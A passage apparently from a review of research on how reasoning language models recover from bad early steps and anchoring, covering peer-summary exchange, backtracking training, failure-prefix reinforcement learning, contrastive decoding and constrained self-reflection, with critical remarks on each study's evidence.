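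*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* proposes running several traces in parallel and letting them exchange information. At regular intervals, each trace produces a summary of at most 256 tokens, and the software inserts some of these summaries into the other traces. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this cut the loss caused by poor openings from 19.9 points to 7.8. On the full AIME 2024 set, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 77.3% when each trace received the four summaries least similar to its own. Passing on the most similar summaries helped less, as expected if traces benefit from receiving an alternative to their current approach. The method needs several simultaneous traces, although QwQ-32B's responses stayed about the same length.

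### Training models to go back

Appending "Wait" to a response can prompt a correction, but someone has to add it. Zhang and colleagues proposed training models to go back without a prompt, using examples in which an apology and the right solution follow a wrong one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviews early work of this kind, which placed a correction directly after each wrong step. This method improved performance on simple reasoning tasks, but the researchers had verified it only on models with 124 million parameters. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to recognise a wrong step and produce a special token that returns it to an earlier state, from which a search starts.

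In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to recover from its own bad openings. This method samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above average, so there is nothing to reinforce if every answer is correct. The strength of the training signal depends on the standard deviation of the scores, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. The standard deviation is about 0.22 when p is 95% and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 50%.

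Researchers started with 2,147 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took a failed attempt and kept enough of its opening that the model's success rate when continuing from there was close to 50%. They then trained the model to finish the problem correctly from that point. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems.

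Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, so most of the gain may come from practising at the right level of difficulty. A separate test gives better evidence of recovery. When the researchers supplied misleading openings of increasing length, accuracy fell more slowly in the models trained on bad openings than in the others. These models also gained less from correct openings, which suggests that they had become more likely to abandon earlier reasoning whether or not it was right.

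When a model corrects an error, the error stays in the context. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) avoids this by training a model to output how many of its preceding tokens to delete. If earlier text causes later errors, deleting it should work better than adding a correction. However, the method targets unsafe content, and its results don't show whether a model can find its own factual errors. The paper also reports that a model trained on data from an earlier backtracking method gave much worse answers to general requests than a standard instruction-tuned model, as judged by Gemini 2.0.

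Some models change their answer without any special training in backtracking. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of writing them as text, so they write no early answer that later tokens have to continue. The researchers counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three steps and a different one then led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. But only 52% of reversals ended at the correct answer, and reversing may not have caused the higher accuracy, because the questions may also have differed in difficulty.

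Ordinary fine-tuning had little effect on anchoring. Huang and colleagues trained small add-on matrices for Llama and Qwen on unanchored conversations from part of SynAnchors. The totals improved by 1.4 and 3.0 points, but results on comparison questions did not change. The totals probably understate the effect, because they include the original results for the questions used in training.

### Changing how the software picks tokens

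Zhang and colleagues point out that common sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens can't prevent an early commitment, because they only narrow the choice of first word. Using a larger model to adjust the token probabilities reduced unsupported claims, but the larger model has to run at every step.

Contrastive decoding uses only the model itself. It compares the predictions from an early layer and the last layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor between them. Suppose an early layer gives the answer 2,000 a probability of 20% and the answer 1,200 a probability of 5%, while the last layer gives them 30% and 25%. The method would favour 1,200, even though 2,000 is still more probable in the last layer, because the probability of 1,200 has grown fivefold and that of 2,000 by only half.

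Subtracting an early prediction should weaken anchoring if anchoring comes only from early layers. On SynAnchors, this method raised Llama's total by about three or four points and lowered Qwen's by at most two. Llama's poor result is consistent with the model processing the anchor early but still using it in the last layers, where subtracting an early prediction would not remove its effect.

Software can also restrict which tokens a model can choose. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, used this to make Qwen3-8B reflect on its mistakes in a fixed format, hoping that a precise diagnosis would stop the model from justifying its first error. After each wrong answer, the model had to choose one of five error types and write a rule for the next attempt. The types were looking in the wrong place, missing a link between facts, inventing a fact, reasoning badly and formatting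 the answer incorrectly. The control version reflected in ordinary prose.

On 100 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, accuracy fell from 50% with free reflection to 38% with the fixed format. Under that format, the model missed 23 questions it had solved with free reflection and solved 11 it had missed, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). It identified formatting as the problem in 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, and in 58 cases it repeated the same error in every attempt. It used an average of about 4,000 reasoning tokens on the 23 questions it missed only with the fixed format, and 2,850 on those it solved under both conditions.

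Zhou calls this "structure snowballing", in which the model attends to the format and misses the real error. The evidence for that explanation is weak because the scoring was often at fault. One question asked over how many centuries some dwellings were built, and the scorer rejected "Three" because the reference answer was "three centuries". Blaming the format was correct there and led to an accepted answer on the next attempt, whereas free reflection led the model to repeat "Three". In another published example, the scorer rejected "Lawson" on the second attempt and accepted it on the third. Zhou credits the success to a better diagnosis, but that diagnosis wrongly favoured the other band.

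The repeated diagnoses may not be snowballing, because nearly identical input at a temperature of 0.1 would often produce the same diagnosis even if the earlier one had no influence. Zhou suggests lifting the format restriction when a correction fails twice, or returning to an earlier point in the reasoning, but did not test either change.
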